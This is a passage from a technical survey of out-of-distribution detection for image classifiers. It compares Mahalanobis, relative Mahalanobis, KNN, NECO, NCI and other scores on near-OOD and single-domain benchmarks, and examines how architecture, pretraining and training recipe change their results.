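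The behaviour of OOD features is probably the most important difference, and NC1 does not measure it. Wu and colleagues' clustering loss helped only when combined with their separation loss. This is consistent with the table of invented distances, where tightening the classes helps only if OOD features do not move inward too. CIDER does not isolate the effect of tightening, because it changes the spacing between classes as well as their width.

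A cleaner experiment would train one architecture at many strengths of a compactness penalty, with several random seeds for each strength. It would compare networks of similar accuracy and measure NC1 on both the training set and held-out ID images. For each network, it would also measure how far OOD features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to ID features, and test a softmax score, a distance score and a norm score. If this relative distance predicted detection better than NC1 did, that could explain how a penalty like CenterLoss might improve detection in one network and worsen it in another.

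## Failure on inputs close to the training classes

Feature C in the running example, (7, 2, 1), represents an input from a new class that resembles class 1. Its residual is 1, the same as A's, so a residual score cannot separate the two. Its direction is about 18 degrees from μ_1, compared with 9 degrees for A, so a cosine score can flag C only if features from the training classes are rarely that far in angle from their class means.

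The distance to μ_1 has the same limitation. If the features of class 1 scatter around μ_1 with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the three directions, only about 0.3% of them lie at least as far out as C, so a detector can flag C while rejecting few inputs from class 1. With a standard deviation of 2, about a third of them lie that far out, and any distance threshold that flags C also rejects them.

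Tighter clusters would therefore make C easier to detect, but only if C's features stay where they are as the clusters tighten. The network may instead map C onto μ_1.

### Lost information and a poor choice of score

A network that separates cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on fur, ears or legs, and dogs have all of these. Training does not require the network to represent whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these three CIFAR-10 classes and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The dog features overlapped heavily with the cat features, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

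That number alone is not enough to identify the cause. The network may have discarded the attributes that distinguish dogs, or it may have kept them in the feature vector, where Mahalanobis distance gives them too little weight. A better score could fix only the second problem.

A short calculation shows how lost information limits every score. Let δ be the largest difference between the share of ID features and the share of OOD features that fall in any one region of feature space. At every threshold, the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts can exceed the share of OOD inputs it accepts by at most δ. The area under such a curve is at most

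AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

If the two distributions are identical, δ is zero and every score computed from the features performs at chance. If δ is 0.5, no score can exceed 87.5%.

Nobody can compute δ directly for real features, but an experiment can show how separable the ID and OOD features are. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. An ordinary detector is fitted without OOD images, so the oracle has an advantage. If the oracle succeeds where a detector fails, the features contain the information needed to separate the images, but the detector's score doesn't use it.

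They ran this test on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The hardest OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. The oracle could not cleanly separate these images from familiar ones. Even with ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 95%.

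This shortfall suggests that the features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, but it does not prove it, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear score may do better. Li and colleagues' conclusion that no feature-based method can remove the shortfall is therefore too strong. Suppose all ID features in the running example lie at the three class means and all OOD features lie at the origin. The feature norm separates them perfectly. Under any linear score, however, the scores of the three means average to the score of the origin, so at most two of the means can score higher than the origin, and the best linear AUROC is 67%.

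### How much of the error comes from the score

The same experiments also provide evidence that existing scores don't use all the available information. The best of six standard detectors, including ViM and energy, always did worse than the oracle.

To find out why, Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and OOD features together and computed Mahalanobis distance on only the leading components, using the number of components that worked best. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the oracle. Most directions in feature space were irrelevant to the task and added noise to the distance.

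An operator cannot select the components that work best on particular OOD inputs without knowing those inputs in advance. In ViT-S/16, a small transformer, the 32 components that most helped detect ImageNet-OOD inputs made detection of textures and iNaturalist considerably worse.

Fitting the ID data more closely doesn't solve the problem either. With ResNet-50 features on ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. As they did, the Gaussian model fit the ID features worse, but OOD detection steadily improved.

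They take all this as evidence that feature-based detectors measure the wrong thing. A detector measures how far an input's features are from the training features, while the operator wants to know whether the input comes from another distribution. The dogs do show that the two can differ. But a detector only needs them to be usefully correlated, and on many far-OOD sets the correlation is strong. The oracle's success on most images also shows that a classifier often retains distinguishing information it was never trained to keep. The objection is strongest for near-OOD inputs, where that information is scarcest and it is hardest to guess where in feature space it lies.

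### How SSB-hard and NINCO were built

SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, is one of two datasets that supply most near-OOD results for ImageNet-1K. It contains 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes chosen by their distance from the training classes in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts that ImageNet uses for its labels.

Distance between labels does not guarantee that an image is unfamiliar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, distinguish two kinds of contamination:

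- **Categorical contamination** occurs when a supposedly new class belongs to a training class. SSB includes rainbow lorikeets, for example, but ImageNet-1K already has a class for lorikeets.
- **Incidental contamination** occurs when an image from a truly new class also contains a familiar object. A photograph of a table knife may show a plate, which is a training class.

They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve OOD datasets and left out unclear cases. Objects from the training classes appeared in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images, 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the texture images, but only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images.

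Contamination can penalise the better model. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background and made a confident prediction, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this. They chose 64 classes, more than half of them from a collection of species photographs, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed a transformer's top five predictions beside each image as a reminder of the thousand training classes. They removed ambiguous images and any in which an object from a training class was even partly visible, and kept 5,879.

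Some decisions about what counts as OOD depend on fine biological distinctions. A northern elephant seal counts as OOD because it lacks external ears and so is not a sea lion. A Sumatran orangutan does not count as OOD because the ImageNet label includes the plain word "orangutan", even though the scientific name in the label refers only to the Bornean species.

### ResNet-50 results on near and far inputs

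Liu and Qin tested detectors on both datasets with an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with iNaturalist as a far-OOD comparison.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 |
| KNN | 62.57 | 79.64 | 86.41 |
| ViM | 65.54 | 78.63 | 89.56 |
| NECO | 74.79 | 82.42 | 92.43 |
| NCI | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 |
| SCALE | 77.34 | 85.37 | 98.02 |

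NCI's lead over softmax confidence shrinks from 8.5 points on iNaturalist to 3.5 on NINCO and 1.8 on SSB-hard. KNN and ViM do worse than softmax confidence on both NINCO and SSB-hard, the near-OOD sets. On iNaturalist, ViM beats softmax confidence by about one point and KNN trails it by two. Both do far better on textures, where ViM scores 97.97% and KNN 97.09%, against 82.43% for softmax confidence.

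For inputs close to the training classes, the logits matter more than the clustering. NCI without its norm term scored 66.81% on SSB-hard, about five points below softmax confidence. NECO and SCALE, which both beat softmax confidence there, use the features and the size of the logits.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, NCI accepted 73.3% of the images in SSB-hard, 53.9% in NINCO and 14.3% in iNaturalist. NINCO and iNaturalist are both nearly free of familiar objects, so contamination cannot explain the gap between them.

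The effect of contamination is harder to judge for SSB-hard. If 41.6% of its images scored like ID inputs, a detector that ranked all the others perfectly would reach an AUROC of 79.2%, and NCI's 73.90% would be close to the maximum. But with a ViT-B/16 in place of the ResNet-50, NCI reached 88.86% on the same dataset, which is above that maximum. Either many images that contain objects from the training classes still score as OOD, or the benchmark's copy of SSB-hard has fewer such images than the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected. Because of this uncertainty, NINCO is the safer measure of near-OOD detection.

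### When NECO loses to softmax confidence

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, and vice versa. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, OOD: CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, OOD: CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100, OOD: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.07 | 75.35 | 77.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.23 | 55.85 | 79.96 |
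| Residual | 76.06 | 45.99 | 72.52 |
| ViM | 85.11 | 67.61 | 86.13 |
| NECO | 86.61 | 70.26 | 88.57 |

On the network trained on CIFAR-100, NECO scored 5.1 points below softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR-10 images but 11.3 points above it on house numbers. Ben Ammar and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 deficit as slight. Their average over the two OOD sets favours NECO, which hides that the geometry hurt detection on CIFAR-10.

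The residual score was below chance on CIFAR-10 images, so these images tended to have shorter residuals than familiar ones, possibly because their whole feature vectors were shorter. NECO avoids this problem by dividing by the vector's norm, but it still underperformed, which suggests that the new classes fell largely within the principal subspace.

Softmax confidence uses the same features as NECO and did better, so at least part of NECO's failure comes from its score. These results therefore do not show that the CIFAR-100 network lost the relevant information.

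### New classes within a narrow subject

A stricter test of near-OOD detection uses training and OOD classes from the same narrow subject. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Domain Feature Collapse* on eleven datasets, each with a single subject such as butterfly species, dishes of food, plant diseases or types of colon tissue. They withheld a random third of the classes from training to use as OOD inputs, and repeated this with five different selections.

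As in OpenOOD, their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, averaged over ten of the datasets, the results on withheld classes were:

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.3 | 61.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4 | 59.9 |
| KNN | 76.1 | 64.4 |
| NCI | 73.3 | 74.5 |

Mahalanobis distance performed as well as softmax confidence, and KNN and NCI performed worse. No score was close to usable in practice, because detecting nearly all inputs from new classes meant rejecting most inputs from the training classes.

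Difficulty varied widely with the subject. KNN had an FPR95 of 40.0% on colon tissue, 73.3% on food and 92.6% on kidney tissue. The choice of withheld classes also noticeably affected the results, so small differences between scores mean little.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

If irrelevant directions are the problem, a detector could try to cancel them using ID data alone. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance that ignores the class labels. Let μ_0 and Σ_0 be the mean and covariance of all training features together. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and its score are

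RMD_c(h) = d_c(h) − d_0(h), with d_0(h) = (h − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0)

s(x) = −min_c RMD_c(h)

Here d_c is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. Up to constants, the score is a log-likelihood ratio that compares how well the best class explains the feature with how well the whole training set does.

A direction that does not distinguish the classes contributes equally to both distances, so its contribution cancels. Ren and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which ID and OOD inputs differed in one direction and had the same mean in all others. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.13%, while RMD separated the inputs perfectly.

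They found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. CIFAR-10 features lay farther out than CIFAR-100 features in the 120 directions of largest variance, but not in the many remaining directions, whose terms outweighed the useful ones.

In the running example, C's squared distance exceeds A's by 11. If the feature vector had 400 more directions in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs varied in the same way, their combined contribution to the squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 28. RMD removes this noise, which would otherwise hide the difference between C and A.

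The example also shows a drawback. With identity within-class covariance, the overall variance of the features is 51 in each direction of the plane (1 within classes plus 50 between them) and 1 along the third axis.

| Feature | Distance to nearest class, d_c | Distance to the whole set, d_0 | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| B (far-OOD) | 91 | 9.0 | 82.0 |
| C (near-OOD) | 14 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
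| D (large part outside) | 82 | 82.6 | −0.6 |
| E (small norm) | 81 | 0.0 | 81.0 |

RMD still separates C from A, but it ranks D as the most familiar of the five. The third axis does not distinguish the classes, so its contribution, including D's large residual, cancels completely. In this idealised setting, RMD discards exactly the information that a residual score uses. It therefore helps detect near-OOD inputs but may weaken detection of other kinds of OOD input.

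Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs in per cent:

| Network and test | Mahalanobis | RMD | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Convolutional network, genomic sequences | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |

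RMD did much better than Mahalanobis distance in two of the tests, but on the CIFAR networks trained from scratch it beat softmax confidence by less than one point. On the fine-tuned ViT, it did worse than Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already made most directions useful for detection, which left little for the subtraction to remove.

Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the genomics network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1% and that of RMD improved. The network had therefore kept the information that RMD used, and anyone who measured only Mahalanobis distance could have wrongly attributed its decline to the features.

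*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also finds that ordinary Mahalanobis distance struggles on near-OOD inputs, and reports that adjusting the covariance improves RMD as well. But all such corrections must estimate the relevant directions from ID data. Li and colleagues object to both RMD and ViM for this reason, because a direction that separates the known classes may not separate them from a new one.

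### When every training image comes from one domain

The loss of information can also affect inputs that look nothing like the training data. For example, a classifier of colon tissue is trained only on microscope images. Features that all these images share don't help distinguish tissue types, so training doesn't push the classifier to represent whether an input is a microscope image.

Yang and colleagues call the result domain feature collapse. They divide an input x into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image and are independent of the class features. Their idealised network chooses a representation z that keeps everything needed to predict the label y and minimises

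I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets the balance between compression and prediction. They prove that I(x_d; z) = 0 at the minimum. Any information that z holds about x_d increases the first term without helping to predict y, so a representation without it always does better.

The theorem has a gap similar to that in arguments from neural collapse. Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, which contains only microscope images. The theorem therefore limits how z responds to differences among those images, but z could still respond strongly to a handwritten digit. Real networks also do not minimise this loss exactly. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to partial compression and acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the mutual information directly.

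*Beyond the Class Subspace*, from the same research group, gives a linear version of the argument that covers unfamiliar inputs. Let x = ya + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed class direction and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes z = Ax and is trained with a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without helping classification, so the optimal A has no such part. If an OOD input differs from a familiar one only by a shift δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the two have identical features. The argument extends beyond the training data because adding δ changes a linear map's output by the same amount at every input, which need not be true of a deep network.

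Evidence from real networks fits a partial collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions their variance is spread across. For a ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2 out of 2,048 dimensions, close to the five that a six-class simplex would occupy. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes.

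However, the networks retained some of the domain signal. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD features had a larger average component outside the main class subspace than ID features did.

### Plainly different inputs that pass

Yang and colleagues tested the colon-tissue network on eight OOD sets from other domains, including digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays. Softmax confidence gave an average FPR95 of 53.0%. The paper's abstract attributes that figure to handwritten digits, but the FPR95 on digits alone was 38.2%. The worst result was on textures, where the detector had to reject 96.1% of the familiar tissue images to catch 95% of the texture images.

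On satellite images, inputs from other domains were harder to detect with softmax confidence than withheld types of land use (49.8% against 41.3%), although inputs closer to the training classes are usually harder to detect.

Much of the failure depended on which score was used. On the colon network's features, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 12.5% and KNN had 13.2%. These features evidently retained much of the domain information, even though the classifier's output did not reflect it.

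A network that never trained on the narrow dataset should retain more. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. Yang and colleagues use its frozen features as a domain filter in front of an ordinary detector:

1. Measure the distance from the input to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's feature space.
2. Reject the input if the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images pass.
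3. Send the remaining inputs to a detector that uses the classifier's own features.

The table shows average FPR95 in per cent for the ResNet-50 networks, over the same ten datasets as before.

| Detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| NCI | 74.5 | 36.1 |
| KNN on the classifier's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| KNN on DINOv2 features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
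| Domain filter, then KNN | 64.3 | 2.5 |

DINOv2 almost never confused one domain with another but was poor at recognising new classes within a domain. The filter combined DINOv2's ability to tell domains apart with the classifier's strength, but it required running a second network and rejected about 1% of familiar inputs outright. It also did not improve detection of withheld classes.

The filter also depends on clean training data. A dataset of rocks contained outliers, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, which raised the threshold so much that FPR95 on other domains remained at 52.5%. Requiring 98% of training images to pass, instead of 99%, reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

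Its success is weaker evidence for the theorem than Yang and colleagues suggest. It proves that DINOv2 features contain domain information, but Mahalanobis distance has low error on some of the classifiers, which shows that supervised features can also contain a good deal of it.

### Teaching the classifier to keep what it would discard

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes to train the missing information back into the classifier. In its method, teacher-guided training, a frozen DINOv2 acts as the teacher. Let u(x) be its feature for an image, μ the average of these features over the training set and P_cls the projection onto the span of the teacher's centred class means. The training target is

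u_dom(x) = (I − P_cls)(u(x) − μ)

This is the teacher's own residual, the part of its feature that does not separate the class means. A small auxiliary head tries to predict it from the classifier's feature h, and the total loss is

L = L_CE + λ (1 − cos(head(h), u_dom(x)))

where L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy and λ is 1. The classifier can satisfy the second term only if h retains information beyond the class labels. After training, the teacher and the auxiliary head are no longer needed, so detection costs nothing extra.

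The following FPR95 values are percentages averaged over eight single-domain datasets. Each pair gives the values for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, first without teacher guidance and then with it.

| Score | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 73.01 → 66.72 | 51.31 → 42.18 |
| Mahalanobis | 70.12 → 59.07 | 25.55 → 13.94 |
| KNN | 70.28 → 68.39 | 34.98 → 22.71 |
| ViM | 70.12 → 60.68 | 26.43 → 15.65 |
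| NCI | 76.48 → 71.26 | 44.77 → 28.14 |

Each row uses the same score and changes only the training, so the gains show that the original features were part of the problem. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, and in the colon network it rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Classification accuracy mostly changed little, although it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

Supervised contrastive training, which CIDER builds on, made detection with Mahalanobis distance worse. It raised FPR95 from 25.55% to 32.02% on other domains and from 70.12% to 80.76% on withheld classes. Making classes more compact does not restore feature directions that the network does not need for its training task.

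The gains from teacher guidance also depended on the student. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on other domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. The paper suggests that a teacher with the same architecture and pretraining provided little new information.

Withheld classes remained hard to detect in every combination. The lowest average FPR95 was 59.07%, so a detector that caught 95% of inputs from the withheld classes would still have rejected more than half of the familiar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes this part of the problem as largely unsolved.

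## How architecture, pretraining and training recipe change the scores

Most of the results so far come from one or two networks each. Müller and Hein tested sixteen scores on 44 public ImageNet models with the same five OOD datasets, and the ranking of the scores nearly reverses between two of those models. On a ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance was the best of the sixteen, with an average FPR95 of 21.0%. ASH, which removes most of a feature's activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy, was near chance at 94.5%. On a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, ASH was the best at 40.6%, and Mahalanobis distance was at chance with 95.5%.

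### From ViT-B/16 to Swin

Two other studies compared a ViT-B/16 with SwinV2, a transformer that processes an image in local windows. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. The studies used different OOD datasets, so scores are comparable only within each pair of columns.

| Score | Ben Ammar and colleagues: ViT-B/16 | SwinV2 | Liu and Qin: ViT-B/16 | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.26 | 78.75 | – | – |
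| Energy | 93.45 | 73.59 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 93.08 | 80.99 | – | – |
| KNN | – | – | 91.44 | 75.88 |
| ViM | 93.56 | 77.29 | 93.31 | 75.76 |
| NuSA | 90.92 | 58.73 | – | – |
| NECO | 94.05 | 80.56 | – | – |
| NCI | – | – | 93.64 | 80.97 |
| SCALE | – | – | 94.09 | 76.71 |
| ASH | 93.33 | 27.05 | 93.14 | 56.57 |

Every score was worse on SwinV2 than on the ViT, by 10 to 66 points. NECO fell from first place to third in AUROC, behind Mahalanobis distance and ReAct. It still had the lowest FPR95, but at 59.19% this was more than twice its value on the ViT. Energy was five points better than softmax confidence on the ViT and five points worse on SwinV2.

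An AUROC of 27% means that OOD inputs usually scored as more familiar than ID inputs, and reversing the sign of the score would have given 73%. The two ASH results on SwinV2 differ partly because ASH has several variants. The 27.05% result comes from one that removes some activations without rescaling the rest.

Accuracy gave no warning of any of this. In Liu and Qin's comparison, the SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier, with 82.94% against 81.14%.

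### Feature width, negative activations and normalisation layers

ViT-B/16 has 768 feature dimensions, too few for the 1,000 ImageNet class means to form a full simplex. If the means span the whole space, no OOD feature can be orthogonal to all of them, which is one reason NECO needs the maximum logit as well as its ratio.

A 768-dimensional feature space is too small for 1,000 class means to form a full simplex, but OOD features could still be nearly orthogonal to the means. If the means had unit length and were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, the typical cosine between any feature and a class mean would be 1/√768, or about 0.04. Width also can't explain the drop on SwinV2, because the base-size model has 1,024 dimensions, enough for a full simplex, and most scores did worse on it than on the narrower ViT.

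Negative activations, which transformers have and standard ResNets lack, are a more plausible cause for ASH. The ASH variant that Müller and Hein tested keeps the largest activations, removes the rest, and multiplies those it keeps by exp(s_1/s_2), where s_1 and s_2 are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. For the feature (4, 1, 1), keeping one coordinate gives s_1 = 6 and s_2 = 4, so the factor is about 4.5. For (4, 1, −5), s_1 is zero and the factor is 1. The rule also removes −5, the coordinate with the largest magnitude, which may have been strong evidence for some class.

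Still, the sign of the activations can't be the whole explanation, because ASH worked well on the ViT-B/16 in both studies. In Müller and Hein's results, ASH had an FPR95 of 49.3% on one ViT-L/16 and 94.5% on another trained with a different recipe.

Negative activations also affect some norm scores. If no coordinate is ever exactly zero, the number of active coordinates is the same for every input, and the correction in the negative-aware norm has no effect.

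A normalisation layer before the classifier can remove the norm's information more directly. Layer normalisation, which a standard ViT applies at this point, subtracts the average coordinate and divides by the standard deviation, so a vector with p coordinates always ends up with length √p. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which makes the lengths differ again. With p = 3, the vectors (1.22, −1.22, 0) and (0, 1.22, −1.22) both have length 1.73. If the gains are 3, 1 and 1, their lengths become 3.87 and 1.73. The norm now depends on which coordinates are active and carries little information about how strongly the network responded overall. This argument rests on the arithmetic. None of these comparisons changes only the normalisation layer, so its share of the effect is unknown.

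### Distillation, label smoothing and augmentation

Ben Ammar and colleagues also tried NECO on DeiT, a vision transformer whose recipe includes distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network, called the teacher. They found limitations and tentatively suggest that distillation is responsible. Müller and Hein's results cast some doubt on this explanation, because NECO was also weak on DeiT III, a later recipe that trains without a teacher. On the base-size model trained only on ImageNet-1K, NECO's FPR95 was 63.5%, compared with 59.7% for softmax confidence.

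Label smoothing changes what counts as a perfect output. With smoothing ε, the target for the correct class is 1 − ε + ε/C, and for each other class it is ε/C. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by

log((1 − ε + ε/C) / (ε/C))

For 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, this gap is about 9.1. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such limit, and its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Under label smoothing, the loss rises when a feature grows past the limit, so training does less to lengthen ID features. Training doesn't impose the limit on OOD features, so one that exceeds it can get a higher maximum logit or energy score than any training image.

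Augmentation can also change where training features lie. MixUp and CutMix train on blends of two images with blended labels, which places training features between the class means. In the running example, training features would then lie near the midpoint of μ_1 and μ_2, so an OOD feature there would be less unusual.

Two ResNet-50 networks tested on the same five OOD datasets show how much the whole training recipe can matter. Their accuracies are 76.65% and 80.9%, which indicates that they were trained differently. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent.

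| Score | Liu and Qin, accuracy 76.65% | Müller and Hein, accuracy 80.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.1 | 72.0 |
| Energy | 50.5 | 95.9 |
| ReAct | 42.5 | 99.4 |
| ASH | 37.0 | 80.3 |
| KNN | 48.8 | 67.8 |
| ViM | 43.3 | 53.1 |

The comparison is rough because most of the figures in the left column come from OpenOOD, which treats OOD as the positive class, so small differences aren't meaningful. But chance is 95% under either convention, and the energy score was useful on the older network but fell to chance on the newer, more accurate one. ReAct, one of the better scores on the older network, classified almost every OOD input as in-distribution on the newer one.

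According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best on every network. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix.

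### Four networks with identical architecture

Müller and Hein's ViT-B/16 networks provide the most detailed evidence on a single score. The table includes four of them, which have the same architecture but different pretraining or fine-tuning. "Augreg" is a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation. Mahalanobis++ is Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to unit length. The last two columns give average FPR95 in per cent.

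| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Variance mismatch | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, augreg | 84.5 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Same pretrained network, different fine-tuning | 85.1 | 0.14 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-21K, another pretraining recipe | 84.3 | 0.12 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 86.2 | 0.17 | 43.2 | 28.1 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both networks started from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning with a different learning rate and different augmentations raised accuracy slightly but doubled the error of Mahalanobis distance.

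Müller and Hein trace the difference to the Gaussian model behind the distance. They test its assumption that all classes share one covariance by measuring how far each class's variance departs from the shared value in a random direction. The mismatch is the average squared relative departure, so a mismatch of 0.05 means a typical departure of about 22%, and the 0.26 they found for a SwinV2 means about 51%.

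The Gaussian model also predicts feature lengths. If h is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared length concentrates around Tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖². With 1,024 coordinates of variance 1 and a mean of zero, nearly all lengths fall between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to the SwinV2's features, and the sample lengths varied as little as predicted. The real features varied widely in length, both between and within classes. Of the four ViT-B/16 networks in their plots, only the augreg ViT had feature lengths close to the prediction.

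### Why short features pass as familiar

On the SwinV2, features with a small norm got a small Mahalanobis distance whether they came from ID or OOD images. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying every OOD feature by a factor α and leaving the ID features unchanged. At α = 2, the detector accepted no OOD inputs. It accepted all of them at α = 0.5 and continued to do so down to α = 0, where every OOD feature is the zero vector.

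The origin can count as familiar even though the class means are supposed to lie away from it, as a high-dimensional version of the running example shows. The features now have 1,024 coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the three means still have length 10. A training feature is at a squared distance of about 1,024 from its own mean, because each coordinate adds 1 on average, while the origin is at a squared distance of 100 from every mean. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks the origin as more familiar than practically any training image, even though assigning those images to the nearest mean still classifies them almost perfectly.

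The usual collapse metric, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, does not detect the problem because it counts only the scatter inside the class-mean span. In this example it is about 0.013, which looks like strong collapse.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 "unit tests" from simple synthetic images, such as black or single-colour pictures and noise, and Mahalanobis distance failed many of them. Müller and Hein later found that such images produce small activations, and therefore short features, in most networks. They count a test as failed if the FPR95 is 10% or more. Mahalanobis distance failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 (a modern convolutional network), 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP-pretrained ViT.

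Photographs of new classes behave differently, in a way that conflicts with the earlier account of the feature norm. NINCO images often had longer features than ImageNet images, in networks with and without extra pretraining. The paper isn't quite consistent about this, since it also attributes the SwinV2's poor result to many NINCO features being comparatively short. Either way, a score that assumes OOD features are short can't be applied to an arbitrary network without checking that assumption.

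### Dividing by the norm

The remedy is to scale each feature to unit length and then re-estimate the class means and covariance from the scaled training features. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the squared distance of a short feature that points in a random direction rises from about 100 to about 1,200, while training features stay near 1,000, so the short feature now looks unfamiliar. A short feature that points exactly along a class mean, like E, still looks familiar.

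Scaling also made the features fit the Gaussian model better. On the SwinV2, the variance mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected 5% came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, so the errors were spread more evenly. All three networks passed all 17 unit tests.

Mahalanobis++ lowered average FPR95 over the 44 ImageNet models from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved detection on 41 of them. It was the best of the sixteen scores on 30 models. ViM, the strongest competitor that doesn't use a Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%. Part of the average improvement comes from the contrastive ResNet-50 from the start of this section, whose FPR95 dropped from 95.5% to 44.5%, but without that model the average still falls by 6.6 points. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

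Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose norms needed no correction. The third was the 80.9%-accurate ResNet-50, where scaling lowered FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 43.0%. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. In these ResNets, the length evidently helps to detect far-OOD inputs, and dividing by it removes that benefit.

The method also improved detection on all eight CIFAR-100 networks. Müller and Hein describe the differences as smaller than on ImageNet, but the difference between their averages (52.5% before and 44.1% after) is slightly larger.

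Scaling narrows the gap between recipes but does not close it. Among the ViT-B/16 networks in the table, FPR95 ranged from 25.7% to 54.2% before scaling and from 28.1% to 38.2% after.

### Pretraining data and classes that are only nominally new

Müller and Hein report results for ten of their architectures both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The FPR95 values below are averages over the ten pairs, in per cent, first without the pretraining and then with it. The SSB-hard values are calculated from their averages for near-OOD data and for NINCO.

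| Score | All five OOD sets | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.8 → 47.6 | 78.4 → 68.9 | 67.0 → 53.9 |
| Energy | 69.7 → 39.3 | 84.9 → 58.1 | 75.9 → 44.7 |
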